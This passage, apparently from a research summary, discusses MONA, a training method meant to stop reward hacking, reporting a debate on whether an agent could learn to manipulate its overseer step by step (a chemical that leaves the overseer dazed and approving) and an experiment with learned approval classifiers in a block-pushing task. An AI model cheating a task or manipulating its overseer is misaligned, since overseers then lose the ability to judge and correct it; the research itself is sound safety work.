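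Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA but thought training was unlikely to reach it. The argument seems to start with an agent that already has the whole plan, whereas training builds behaviour from small changes, each of which has to get more approval than what it replaces. Filan answered with a case in which the small changes do get more approval. A system that makes chemicals finds, by chance, one that leaves the overseer slightly dazed and pleased. The overseer foresees a good rating, approves, and so encourages a stronger version. Lindner had no reason why this couldn't happen and said it depended on how likely such a path was.

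After the exchange, the remaining disagreement is about what the overseer knows. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward won't approve of the first step, and neither will one who foresees both the reward and the bad route to it. The danger is an overseer who foresees the reward but not the route. Lindner considers this unlikely when a person thinks through the steps. It's more likely when the agent sets up a company or another computer program, because the overseer may know the new entity's goal without knowing how it will pursue it.

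### Learning the approval

In the block-pushing experiment, the approval came from a calculated policy that was known to be good. Real overseers will often be models that learned from examples, and these can make errors that a calculation doesn't. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the calculated approval with two learned classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it was part of cheating, and the difference between the two was used as the approval.

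The best version never cheated in the test, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and most settings were run only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result shows that the software works, but it barely tests whether learned approval is safe. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

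Heath also suggests trying MONA on recommender systems that gradually change what users want. A one-step objective would remove the system's reason to give users a new taste, as in the example of the outrage clips. The overseer would still have to judge whether each recommendation benefits the user. Heath has not tested the idea.
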